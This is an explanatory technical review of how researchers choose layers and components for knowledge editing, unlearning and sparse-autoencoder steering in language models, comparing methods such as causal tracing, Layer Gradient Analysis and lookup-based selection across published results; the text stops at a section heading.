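Causal tracing is a poor guide to the best layer for an edit, so researchers can instead make trial edits at every layer and keep the layer where the edits work best. To compare layers, they have to choose a measure of success. Datta and colleagues used rewrite accuracy, the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicts correctly on the edited prompt. They call it the most important metric in knowledge editing.

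### One fixed layer for all facts

Datta and colleagues define a golden layer as a single layer where editing every fact in a set works about as well as editing each fact at its own best layer. To find out whether such layers exist, they edited every fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They used R-ROME, a more stable variant of ROME, and five datasets: ZSRE, Counterfact, WikiCounterfact, WikiRecent and WikiBio. In WikiBio, the new answer is a long statement about a person instead of a word or two.

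In six of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the best fixed layer was not significantly worse than the best layer for each fact, and most of the significant differences were small. On the four datasets other than WikiCounterfact, the fixed layer was 1.9 percentage points worse on average. Most of that gap came from WikiBio, where it was 6.4 points worse in GPT-2 XL and 7.6 points worse in Gemma3-12B. The comparison also favors choosing a layer for each fact, because picking the best of 48 results benefits from every lucky edit, and nobody could make that choice in advance.

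In practice, a researcher would choose the layer on a small sample. Datta and colleagues used about 10% of each dataset, which is roughly 100 facts for ZSRE and 30 for WikiBio, and tested the chosen layer on the rest. The chosen layer was the best one on the test set in only three of the 15 combinations, but its rewrite accuracy was on average only 0.7 points below that of the best layer. The gap exceeded 1.6 points in only one combination (Gemma3-12B on ZSRE, at 4.4).

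Several layers are often nearly as good as the best one. In Gemma3-12B on Counterfact, selecting on the sample gave layer 8 and selecting on the full test set gave layer 35, with rewrite accuracies of 0.994 and 1.000.

A layer chosen on one dataset usually works on another, with an average shortfall of 1.8 points. WikiBio is again the exception. In Gemma3-12B, the layer chosen on Counterfact scored 0.681 on WikiBio, about 17 points less than the layer chosen on a WikiBio sample, so a layer that suits short answers may not suit long ones.

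### Layer Gradient Analysis

Trying 100 facts at each of 48 layers takes 4,800 edits. Datta and colleagues avoid them with Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA), which makes no edits at all. For each fact in the sample, they compute how the model's loss changes with the MLP weights of layer L, once for the old answer and once for the new one. (The loss is low when the model finds an answer likely.) If g(L) and g′(L) are these two gradients, the layer's score is

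φ(L) = Σ g(L) · g′(L),

summed over the sample. They discard layers with outlying scores and choose the highest of the rest.

Suppose layer A has the gradients (3, 0) for the old answer and (2, 1) for the new one, and layer B has (1, 4) and (4, −1). Layer A scores 6, while layer B scores 0 because its gradients, though longer, are perpendicular.

The argument for this score is that a high value guarantees that a small change to the weights is enough to lower the loss on the new answer. To lower that loss by a small amount δ, a layer's weights must move by at least δ/‖g′‖, where ‖g′‖ is the length of the gradient. Because g · g′ is never more than ‖g‖‖g′‖, this minimum distance is at most δG/φ for a single fact, where G is the length of the longest old-answer gradient in any layer.

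Despite the guarantee, the highest-scoring layer can still need a larger change than another layer. In the example, layer A needs a change of 0.45δ and layer B only 0.24δ. A positive score also means that a small gradient step towards the new answer makes the old answer more likely, which is odd to look for when the new answer should replace the old one. This may do no harm, because R-ROME doesn't change the weights by such a step, but LGA has to be justified by its results.

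An earlier method, SaLEM, uses only the gradient for the new answer, g′. To test whether the old answer's gradient helps, Datta and colleagues also ranked layers by the length of g′ alone on WikiBio. The results were the same as the full method's in LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. In GPT-2 XL, rewrite accuracy was 0.406 with g′ alone and 0.748 with the product of the two gradients, so the evidence for using both comes from one model.

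In GPT-2 XL, LGA was from about 30 to more than 60 times as fast as trying every layer, while causal tracing was sometimes no faster. The table compares the rewrite accuracy of R-ROME edits at layers chosen in different ways.

| Model and dataset | Tracing | LGA | Trial edits on sample | Best fixed layer | Best layer per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ZSRE | 0.967 | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
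| GPT-2 XL, WikiBio | 0.689 | 0.748 | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.890 |
| GPT-2 XL, WikiRecent | 0.962 | 0.974 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.997 |
| LLaMA2-7B, ZSRE | 0.959 | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.967 | 0.969 |
| LLaMA2-7B, WikiBio | 0.882 | 0.956 | 0.984 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| LLaMA2-7B, WikiRecent | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| Gemma3-12B, ZSRE | 0.858 | 0.954 | 0.933 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Gemma3-12B, WikiBio | 0.682 | 0.812 | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.930 |
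| Gemma3-12B, WikiRecent | 0.971 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.979 | 0.999 |

LGA matches or beats tracing in every row, with large gains on WikiBio. But trial edits on the sample do better than LGA in every row except Gemma3-12B on ZSRE, though for that model on WikiRecent the difference is too small to appear after rounding. A researcher who can run a few thousand trial edits has little reason to use gradients instead.

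### Gains and losses on other goals

Datta and colleagues also measured rephrase accuracy, locality, portability, and fluency. Rephrase accuracy is rewrite accuracy on a paraphrase of the prompt. Locality is the share of tokens on out-of-scope prompts that the edited model predicts as it did before the edit. Portability covers related questions, such as those that take one step of reasoning from the new fact. Fluency is lower for repetitive text. The overall score is the average, after rescaling, of whichever of these a dataset supports.

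LGA usually has the best overall score. In GPT-2 XL, it beat tracing in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and editing method, although SaLEM did better than both on WikiRecent. The average gain over tracing on the other four datasets was 1.9%. Choosing the layer by gradient sometimes improves both rewrite accuracy and locality, as on WikiBio in Gemma3-12B, where rewrite accuracy rose from 0.682 to 0.812 and locality from 0.655 to 0.800.

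The one loss to tracing in GPT-2 XL came on WikiBio with EMMET, a method that extends ROME to batches of facts.

| Layer chosen by | Rewrite | Locality | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | 0.826 | 0.389 | 0.861 | 0.692 |
| LGA | 0.843 | 0.279 | 0.889 | 0.671 |

Someone who looked only at rewrite accuracy would choose the LGA layer, gaining less than 2 points of rewrite accuracy but losing 11 points of locality. If rewrite accuracy and fluency have equal weight, the LGA layer scores higher overall only when locality gets less than about 17% of the total weight. With R-ROME on the same dataset, LGA gained 5.9 points of rewrite accuracy and lost only 1.1 points of locality, so it scores higher overall unless locality gets more than about 73% of the weight.

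Such a large loss is unusual. In GPT-2 XL, pairing ZSRE, WikiBio and WikiRecent with each of the three editing methods gives nine combinations. LGA had lower locality than tracing in seven of them, but in six of those seven the loss was about one point or less.

On ZSRE, Datta and colleagues also tried random layers, averaging the results of three.

| Model | Layer chosen by | Rewrite | Rephrase | Locality | Portability | Overall |
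|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Tracing | 0.967 | 0.747 | 0.961 | 0.484 | 0.694 |
| GPT-2 XL | Random | 0.854 | 0.592 | 0.970 | 0.478 | 0.635 |
| GPT-2 XL | LGA | 0.985 | 0.815 | 0.954 | 0.476 | 0.711 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Tracing | 0.959 | 0.886 | 0.992 | 0.583 | 0.855 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Random | 0.958 | 0.812 | 0.989 | 0.565 | 0.831 |
| LLaMA2-7B | LGA | 0.963 | 0.899 | 0.993 | 0.595 | 0.862 |
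| Gemma3-12B | Tracing | 0.858 | 0.704 | 0.942 | 0.499 | 0.751 |
| Gemma3-12B | Random | 0.820 | 0.769 | 0.799 | 0.447 | 0.709 |
| Gemma3-12B | LGA | 0.954 | 0.880 | 0.774 | 0.520 | 0.782 |

LGA has the best overall score in all three models, but random layers have better locality in GPT-2 XL and Gemma3-12B. The tradeoff is largest in Gemma3-12B, where the LGA layer scores 10 points higher than the tracing layer on rewrite accuracy and 18 points higher on rephrase accuracy, but 17 points lower on locality. Which of the two layers is better depends on whether the user cares more about inserting the new fact or preserving the model's other knowledge.

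Locality can't replace rewrite accuracy as the only score, because an edit that does nothing has perfect locality. In GPT-2 XL, the last layer had the best locality on all five datasets, with scores above 0.995. Editing that layer probably changes almost nothing, as in GPT-J. Low locality isn't always caused by the edit, either. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* notes that a locality score based on generated answers also depends on how well the model recalled the neighbouring facts before the edit.

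The best layer on ZSRE differs for almost every goal (the numbering starts at 0).

| Goal | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA2-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite accuracy | 19 | 10 | 18 |
| Rephrase accuracy | 17 | 6 | 40 |
| Locality | 47 | 3 | 11 |
| Portability | 29 | 12 | 22 |
| Overall | 16 | 7 | 19 |

These differences matter less in LLaMA2-7B, where editing random layers still gave a locality of 0.989. Portability was low at every layer. The best layer scored only 0.48 in GPT-2 XL, 0.60 in LLaMA2-7B and 0.55 in Gemma3-12B, so a model that has learned a new fact often fails to draw conclusions from it, whichever layer is edited.

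One way to balance the goals is to choose the layer by a combined score from the start. In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) made 1,000 separate Counterfact edits at every layer of Llama-3-8B and ranked the layers by the harmonic mean of success on the edited prompt, on paraphrases and on neighbouring facts. Layer 1 scored best, with 100% success on the edited prompt, 98.1% on paraphrases and 85.7% on neighbouring facts. It also scored best for Llama-2-7B, where earlier work had recommended layer 5. A single low score reduces the harmonic mean more than it reduces an ordinary average. For the EMMET edits on WikiBio, using the harmonic mean would widen tracing's lead over LGA from 2 points to about 10.

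The choice of layer can also depend on the number of edits. When Datta and colleagues made ten edits in a row to the same model, LGA's average overall score was 7.9% higher than tracing's. But in Gemma3-12B on ZSRE, the LGA layer's rewrite accuracy, which had been well ahead with single edits, fell to 0.489, below the tracing layer's 0.650. Ten facts are too few to say much about either layer, but this result is a reason to repeat the trial edits under the conditions in which the edited model will be used.

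### Supplied answer tokens

Datta and colleagues measured rewrite accuracy with teacher forcing, so it also depends on help that a real user can't give. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that under teacher forcing, the model receives the question together with the correct answer and predicts all the answer's tokens in one pass. In free generation, the model has to continue from its own earlier tokens.

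Suppose an edit should make a model answer "New York City", with one token per word, but its first token is "Paris". With teacher forcing, the model still receives "New" and "York" and may correctly predict "York" and "City", which gives a rewrite accuracy of 0.67 even though its freely generated answer is wrong. The gap can be larger for long answers. The best fixed-layer rewrite accuracy for GPT-2 XL on WikiBio is 0.826. If the model predicts each token correctly with that probability and the errors are independent, it reproduces a full 30-token answer only about 0.3% of the time.

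*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested edits under more realistic conditions. The researchers built the QAEdit dataset from ordinary question-answering datasets and edited models on questions the models had answered incorrectly. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% success in Llama-2-7B, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. That average includes one method that succeeded on only 1.2% of questions. R-ROME, the variant that Datta and colleagues used, reached 58.5%.

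Further tests of Llama-3-8B on 3,000 questions separate the causes. The first row of the table is the usual test of R-ROME, and each later row changes one more condition.

| Condition changed | Success |
|---|---|
| None (usual test) | 98.5% |
| A task instruction precedes the question | 93.0% |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% |
| A language model judges the answer, instead of a count of matching tokens | 78.3% |
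| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% |

Teacher forcing explains only 8 of the 43 points lost. The largest loss comes from letting the model continue past the length of the correct answer. Rewrite accuracy does not detect problems in this extra text, though some are harmless. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics and then kept repeating the name. But another, asked when April Fools' Day ends, answered that "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

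*KLOD* (2026) repeated its comparison of editing methods with free generation, using 500 Counterfact cases after 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, and its main conclusions held. Teacher forcing can make every method look better than it is without changing how the methods rank.

### Does the best layer change under free generation?

The same could be true of layers, but neither *The Mirage of Model Editing* nor *KLOD* compares layers. A direct test would score the same edits both ways at every layer. The closest evidence comes from studies that used editing methods other than ROME and compared layers only under free generation.

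In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one part of a model at a time on 1,000 ZSRE facts. In Llama-3-8B, they tried 160 locations, five in each of the 32 layers: the whole layer, all of attention, the whole MLP block and each of two MLP matrices. Almost every location gave near-perfect success on the edited questions, so this score could hardly help them choose between locations.

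The layers did differ on the other goals. Success on paraphrases was highest in early layers, around 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around 20 to 25. Edits to later layers did less damage to general ability, measured with tests of mathematics, knowledge and translation. The study prioritized general ability and chose an MLP matrix in layer 22 for Llama-3-8B. If it had prioritized paraphrases, it would probably have chosen an early layer. It did choose an early layer, layer 6, for Qwen2.5-7B.

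In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared blocks of five layers by having a language model judge complete generated answers. They first fine-tuned MLP weights in the chosen layers, then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for giving the new answer in its own generated text. All values are percentages.

| Model | Layers | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
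| Llama-3-8B | 7–11 | 73.5 | 63.1 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12–16 | 78.1 | 58.3 | 24.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17–21 | 76.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5–9 | 88.6 | 53.5 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 13–17 | 79.6 | 42.6 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 23–27 | 83.0 | 52.9 | 7.3 |

In Llama-3-8B, choosing by success on the edited questions alone would select layers 12 to 16, but layers 7 to 11 do better on paraphrases and locality. In the DeepSeek model, the earliest block is best on all three measures. The goals can therefore still conflict under free generation, though not in every model.

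Poor results in free generation do not necessarily mean the layer is wrong, either. When Li and colleagues added their reinforcement learning stage to an existing fine-tuning method, success on ZSRE in Llama-3-8B rose from 16.6% to 62.9%, but locality fell from 29.3% to 24.9%.

Datta and colleagues came closest to testing their own choice of layers this way with UnKE, a dataset of longer texts. They scored the edited models mainly by how closely the generated text matched a reference. LGA had the best overall score in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B but the worst in Gemma3-12B, at 0.364 compared with 0.384 for tracing and 0.472 for SaLEM. They tested on only 135 examples and used 15 others to choose the layers, but the result shows that LGA's advantage in Gemma3-12B on ZSRE doesn't extend to every kind of answer.

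Even a correct answer in free generation shows only what the model writes. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) argues that tests of this kind, with or without teacher forcing, can't establish whether the new fact has replaced the old one inside the model. A layer can therefore have the best result on every score in this comparison while the old fact remains elsewhere in the model.

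## Removing and editing facts about athletes: output scores against the lookup mechanism

Whether the old fact survives an edit may depend on which components researchers change. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* by comparing components selected for their effect on the output with components where the model looks up the fact. They also studied unlearning, which means training a model to stop giving a piece of information.

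### Looking up a fact and extracting the answer

Like Meng and colleagues, Guo and colleagues divide factual recall into two stages. In the lookup stage, early MLP blocks add information about an athlete, including their sport, to the residual stream. In the extraction stage, later attention heads and MLP blocks carry the sport to the end of the prompt and turn it into a logit.

An invented example shows why a score based on the output favours extraction over lookup. Suppose six MLP blocks do the lookup, each adding 1 to a "basketball" direction in the residual stream, and one attention head extracts the result by reading the total and raising the "basketball" logit by 6. In a corrupted run, restoring the head's output raises the logit by 6, but restoring one MLP block's output raises it by only 1, so the head ranks far above every MLP block.

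Suppose a multiple-choice question about the same athlete relies on a different head, which turns the same total into the letter B. Editing the six MLP blocks then changes both answers, but editing the first head changes only the answer to the original prompt.

### How they found the lookup components

For athletes, Guo and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the sport from the model's activations after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so the researchers selected the MLP blocks in those layers. They also relied on prior knowledge, leaving out some attention heads after layer 2 that affected how the model represented the sport, because those heads could have other functions and earlier work attributed lookup mainly to MLP blocks.

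Probes don't work for CounterFact because its answers don't fall into a few categories. Guo and colleagues instead used path patching twice, with the logit difference as the score both times. They first measured each component's direct effect on the logits to identify the extraction components. They then measured how much each MLP block changed the logit difference through those components, and kept the blocks that changed it by more than 0.02. In the invented example, this procedure would find the head and then the six blocks that feed it.

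### The selections and the tests

The sports dataset covers 1,567 athletes in basketball, baseball and football. In one task, Guo and colleagues reassigned 16 or 64 athletes to one of the other two sports. In others, they reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf, or made the model unlearn that sport. They also edited 16 or 64 facts from CounterFact at once, or 64 in four batches.

They compared the lookup components with those chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching and at random, keeping the number of parameters equal. They also trained all MLP blocks and, separately, the whole model. In each case they changed the weights by gradient descent, using a loss that also preserved the model's performance on other facts and general text.

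The selections performed almost equally well on the original prompts. For 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma-7B, the lookup, causal tracing and whole-model edits all produced the new answer at least 99.9% of the time, each at the best learning rate tested for it. They preserved 98.0%, 98.2% and 98.8% of other facts, respectively.

Their results differed on the harder tests. The table shows accuracy after unlearning basketball. Lower values are better in the two basketball columns. MMLU tests general knowledge.

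| Components trained | Basketball, original prompt | Basketball, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

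After training on the attribution patching selection, the model never answered "basketball" on the original prompt but still chose it for more than three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. On those questions, both output scores did far worse than training the whole model. The lookup selection did only 8.6 points better than training the whole model, and this difference is hard to interpret because a model that knew nothing would pick basketball from the four sports about 25% of the time. A lower rate may mean that the model has learned to avoid the word rather than forgotten more.

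The random selection failed even on the original prompt. Guo and colleagues trained it with settings tuned for causal tracing, which may be part of the reason.

In edits to individual athletes, the lookup selection produced the new sport on multiple-choice questions over 40% more often than any other selection. When the edit changed a whole sport to golf, the selections differed little. On CounterFact, the lookup selection did best on multiple-choice questions and changed slightly fewer neighbouring facts. It also did best on paraphrases, except when the edits came in batches, where random components did better. In a separate experiment that set weights to zero instead of retraining them, the selections did not differ significantly on the paraphrase and neighbourhood tests.

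To test relearning, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. If the old answers return for the athletes left out of retraining, the edit probably left the information in place. Up to 63% of the information came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% for lookup, but the whole-model, all-MLP and random edits were close to lookup. The test was uninformative for the other tasks, because a model that relearns half the basketball players can guess the rest, and because no selection regained more than 7% on CounterFact.

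Probes on the edited models gave similar results. After edits guided by the output scores, the probes could still read the true sport from early layers with almost 100% accuracy, while they were least accurate after lookup edits. But this test favours the lookup selection, because Guo and colleagues chose those layers with the same kind of probe.

### Did the output scores really select extraction components?

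In Gemma-7B, causal tracing and attribution patching both gave high scores to late MLP blocks. In Gemma-2-9B, causal tracing also picked out some lookup layers. Guo and colleagues measured how much of each mechanism the two methods' selections covered for 16 CounterFact facts. Attribution patching covered 60% of the parameters in the extraction MLPs and 9% of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing covered 30% of the extraction parameters and 36% of the lookup parameters. The parameter counts match Gemma-2-9B, the model most favourable to causal tracing.

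They then trained masks that set about 6 million of the selected weights to zero. With causal tracing, the mask removed 0.15% of the extraction MLP weights and 0.13% of the lookup weights. With attribution patching, it removed 0.14% and 0.12%. Guo and colleagues see this as support for their explanation, but such small differences can hardly account for the gap on multiple-choice questions. Attribution patching had also made few lookup weights available, and the mask removed those at about six times the rate of the extraction MLP weights, so training apparently favored lookup weights where they were available.

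Output scores can also select early layers. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), an entry in an unlearning competition, restored hidden states in the open model OLMo and selected layers 0 to 5. Whether output scores favor extraction therefore depends on the model and on how researchers apply the score.

### Does localisation help unlearning at all?

Training the whole model came close to the lookup selection in several tests, so researchers may not need to find the right components. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared random selection with three published methods for choosing components. The models had to forget a tenth of 4,000 question–answer pairs about fictitious authors. Each published method ranked the vectors that individual MLP neurons add to the residual stream, and Lee and colleagues trained only the top 10%.

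The measure was the area under a curve of retention against forgetting, where a larger area is better. Random vectors scored 0.529 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.582 in OLMo2-7B, while the best of the three methods scored 0.525 and 0.542.

The methods might have missed the right vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues changed only a random tenth of the vectors when teaching the models the facts to be forgotten, so they knew where the information was. They then applied four unlearning methods either to those vectors or to a different tenth. Unlearning worked better on the vectors that held the facts in 9 of 16 comparisons and on the other vectors in 7, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

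This is strong evidence that the location of a fact doesn't determine how well researchers can trade forgetting against retention. It is weaker evidence against the results for athletes, because Lee and colleagues didn't test relearning or a change to multiple choice, the tests on which the selections had differed most.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, did test relearning. They trained personal details of invented people into known weights of two OLMo models, keeping the details to forget in separate weights from those to retain. They then compared existing unlearning methods with a simple gradient method that could change only the weights holding the details to forget.

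In the smaller model, the existing method SimNPO removed email addresses nearly as well as the restricted method, but its precision in targeting the right weights was only 0.515, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The restricted method's precision was 0.915. When Boglioni and colleagues retrained the models on other people's details, the restricted method leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO protected numerical details such as phone numbers equally well. The main comparison doesn't include a version of the simple method restricted to random weights, so some of the benefit may come from changing fewer weights.

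*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reports similar results. Existing unlearning methods hardly altered the vectors that encode a concept and mostly suppressed their use. Ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

But resisting different attacks may require editing different layers. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) found that unlearning in middle layers balanced forgetting and retention well, but that later layers did much better against membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a text was in the training data. The athlete experiments, by contrast, favour early layers.

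Editing the right location may still cause side effects if the model uses the same structures for what it should forget and what it should keep. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small models on the same Wikipedia text, separating biology from other topics to different degrees. At the same level of forgetting, the damage to other topics was about a quarter as large in the most separated models as in the least separated one. This held for two unlearning methods, but the benefit was much smaller for a third.

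### Components that change during later training

Researchers usually locate components before they train the model, but training can change which components matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B during fine-tuning. They measured circuit distance, the sum of the absolute changes in every connection's effect on the output. Attention components usually changed more than MLP components, even on some tasks the model had already mastered.

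Circuit distance can overstate how much a circuit has changed. If the effects of two connections grow from 3 and 1 to 6 and 2, the distance is 4, but their ranking stays the same. A direct test is to train only the components located beforehand and compare the result with that of training random components.

Chen and colleagues did this with 800 components in Mistral-7B, training the model on arithmetic while trying to preserve its performance on science questions. Training the located components worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP parts. Training fewer parameters probably helped more than the choice of components. Arithmetic accuracy changed little as the number of components increased from 500 to 4,000, staying between 0.71 and 0.76 for located components and between 0.72 and 0.75 for random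 ones.

They also located components in a model after unrestricted fine-tuning, then trained only those components in the original model. This gave substantially better results on arithmetic, which suggests that the original circuit had missed components that became useful later. The method is impractical because it requires training the model twice.

Located components did work better than random ones for unlearning biological knowledge. The table compares this with unlearning induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence.

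| Task to unlearn | Components trained | Forgetting | Accuracy on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Whole model | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| Biology | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| Biology | Located | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Induction | Whole model | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Induction | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Induction | Located | 95.5% | 36.7% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the model carries out each task. Induction depends mainly on attention, while factual knowledge depends more on MLP blocks, whose role changes less during training. This would also make the lookup MLPs for athletes a fairly stable target. But located components beat random ones by only 2.0 and 1.6 points for biology, and by 0.3 and 0.8 for induction, so stability by itself doesn't bring a large benefit. The study also selected circuits by their effects on the output, so it doesn't show how long a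 selection made with probes would remain useful.

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried revising the selection partway through unlearning. Their method uses a short trial to decide whether to compare the current selection with versions that replace up to 10% of it. In their main test with one unlearning objective, revision improved the result in six cases and made no difference in the other six. The mean gain was 0.165 but the median was only 0.0025, so a few cases produced most of the benefit. It is unsurprising that no case got worse, because the method can always keep the original selection.

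### Scores that are not read at the output

An output score can find lookup components if researchers already know which route to measure. The lookup selection for CounterFact used the logit difference, but it found different components from attribution patching because it counted only the effect that passed through the extraction stage. The athlete experiments therefore don't imply that researchers always have to measure a component's effect on internal representations instead of the output.

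An internal score can also accurately identify where a fact is stored and still be a poor guide to where to remove it. Qian and colleagues trained synthetic facts into known sets of parameters, then tested a score that distinguished those parameters from others almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.981, where 0.5 is chance. Yet the storage location was the better place to unlearn the fact in only 17 of 36 cases. Changing LoRA parameters, which are small matrices added alongside a model's original weights, gave the better result in 35 of the 36, so always choosing LoRA would have worked much better than following the score. Hase and colleagues had found a similar mismatch for editing, but their locations came from causal tracing and might have been wrong.

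The best parameters to edit also depend on the unlearning objective. Qian and colleagues selected equally large sets of parameters for two related objectives, and the sets shared only about a quarter of their members (a Jaccard index of about 0.143). A storage score that doesn't depend on the objective would select the same set for both.

They therefore score each group of parameters by the predicted effect of the actual update:

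score = [F − max(R, P, 0)] / (|N| + ε).

F is the predicted forgetting, R and P are the predicted damage to retained knowledge and to other protected behaviour, N is the change in unrelated behaviour, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose group A has F = 4, R = 1, P = 3 and N = 0.5, while group B has F = 2, R = P = 0.5 and N = 0.5. Ignoring ε, A scores 2 and B scores 3, so B ranks higher even though changing A would remove more of the unwanted knowledge.

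Combined with revision during training, this score did better on average than ten other selection methods in 19 of 20 comparisons, though several margins were close to zero. It is a single number, but it predicts the effects of the planned change, including the side effects that matter to the researcher.

Other researchers use several tests without combining them into one formula. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) removes a person's identity from models that process images and text. It selects MLP layers by causal tracing, transplanting weights between models, and analysing interference. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) still uses causal tracing alone, averaging the effects over 1,000 prompts and unlearning facts in the layers with the highest values.

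## Choosing features and layers for steering

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so researchers can try a feature, check the result and then remove it. But a sparse autoencoder can supply tens of thousands of features for a single layer, which is far too many to try. Researchers therefore shortlist features by a score, as they do with attention heads.

### Features and the text that activates them

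A sparse autoencoder rewrites one layer's activation vector x as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from the active ones:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec.

The function σ sets small values to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the number of active features. To steer with a feature, a researcher raises its entry in the vector a and passes the decoder's output to the next layer. This adds a multiple of the feature's column of W_dec to the residual stream.

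A feature thus has encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and decoder weights, which determine what it adds to the stream. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) write that practitioners usually choose features by reading the tokens that activate them most strongly, then try out different steering strengths. Those tokens are evidence about the encoder, but the effect of steering depends on the decoder.

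Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate the risk in *From Input to Output* with a feature that is active on "cat" and "kitten" but makes the model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely". They had an AI agent describe what activates each feature and what the feature promotes. For 70.7% of the features with reliable descriptions of both, the two descriptions differed in meaning.

### The input score and the output score

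*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) turns this distinction into two scores and applies them to Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google. Both scores use the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's normalised decoder direction by the matrix that produces the logits. The result shows which tokens the feature would promote if it acted directly on the output. The 20 tokens with the highest values form a list L.

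The input score measures whether the feature is active on the tokens in L. For each feature, Arad and colleagues took 20 to 100 sentences in which it was strongly active and noted the token that activated it most in each sentence. If T is the collection of these tokens,

S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T).

The output score measures whether steering makes the tokens in L more likely. They ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," after raising the feature by ten times the activation of the most active feature. They then found the token in L that the model ranked highest. If r is its rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary,

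P = (1 − r/V) × p, S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered).

The rank hardly matters in this formula. A token at rank r can have a probability of at most 1/r, so a token with a probability of 0.01 is among the top 100. Gemma-2 has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is at least 0.9996 for such a token. Unless the output score is tiny, it nearly equals the probability of one token from L under strong steering.

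In Gemma-2-2B, a layer 8 feature whose top token is "primary" has an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with this feature had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature whose top token is "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. Steering with it at a well-chosen strength produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair, and at high strength the model repeated "hair".

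Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between mostly scored low on both.

Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. One such feature, in layer 18, has "contact" at the top of its list, but steering with it made the model write "lenses". The feature seems to prepare the model for the word that follows "contact" instead of making it write "contact". Arad and colleagues found this tendency in features with input scores of at least 0.1, even when their output scores were high, and suggest that such features may be less useful for steering.

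### A test that counts the same tokens

To test whether the output score predicts good steering, Arad and colleagues generated 50 short texts with each feature and counted how many tokens from L appeared in each text. They call the average count generation success. For each feature, they excluded steering strengths that produced more than three tokens from L per text, then chose the strength with the highest ratio of generation success to perplexity.

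Without a filter, generation success averaged about 0.5 to 0.6 in the two models. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by around 0.4. Removing the same number of features at random did not raise it significantly.

A researcher could get part of the improvement just by ignoring the early layers, since features from the later layers averaged about 0.8 before any filtering. The output score still helped within the later layers, where the strictest threshold again raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4.

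The larger problem is that the output score and generation success depend on the same 20 tokens. The output score is the probability of one of them after a neutral prompt, and generation success is how often they appear in text generated from 50 similar prompts. The result shows that one quick run predicts what happens in longer texts, but not that the feature steers towards the concept a researcher has in mind. For example, a feature labelled "cats" that promotes "cute" could score well on both measures.

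### How large is the gain on AxBench?

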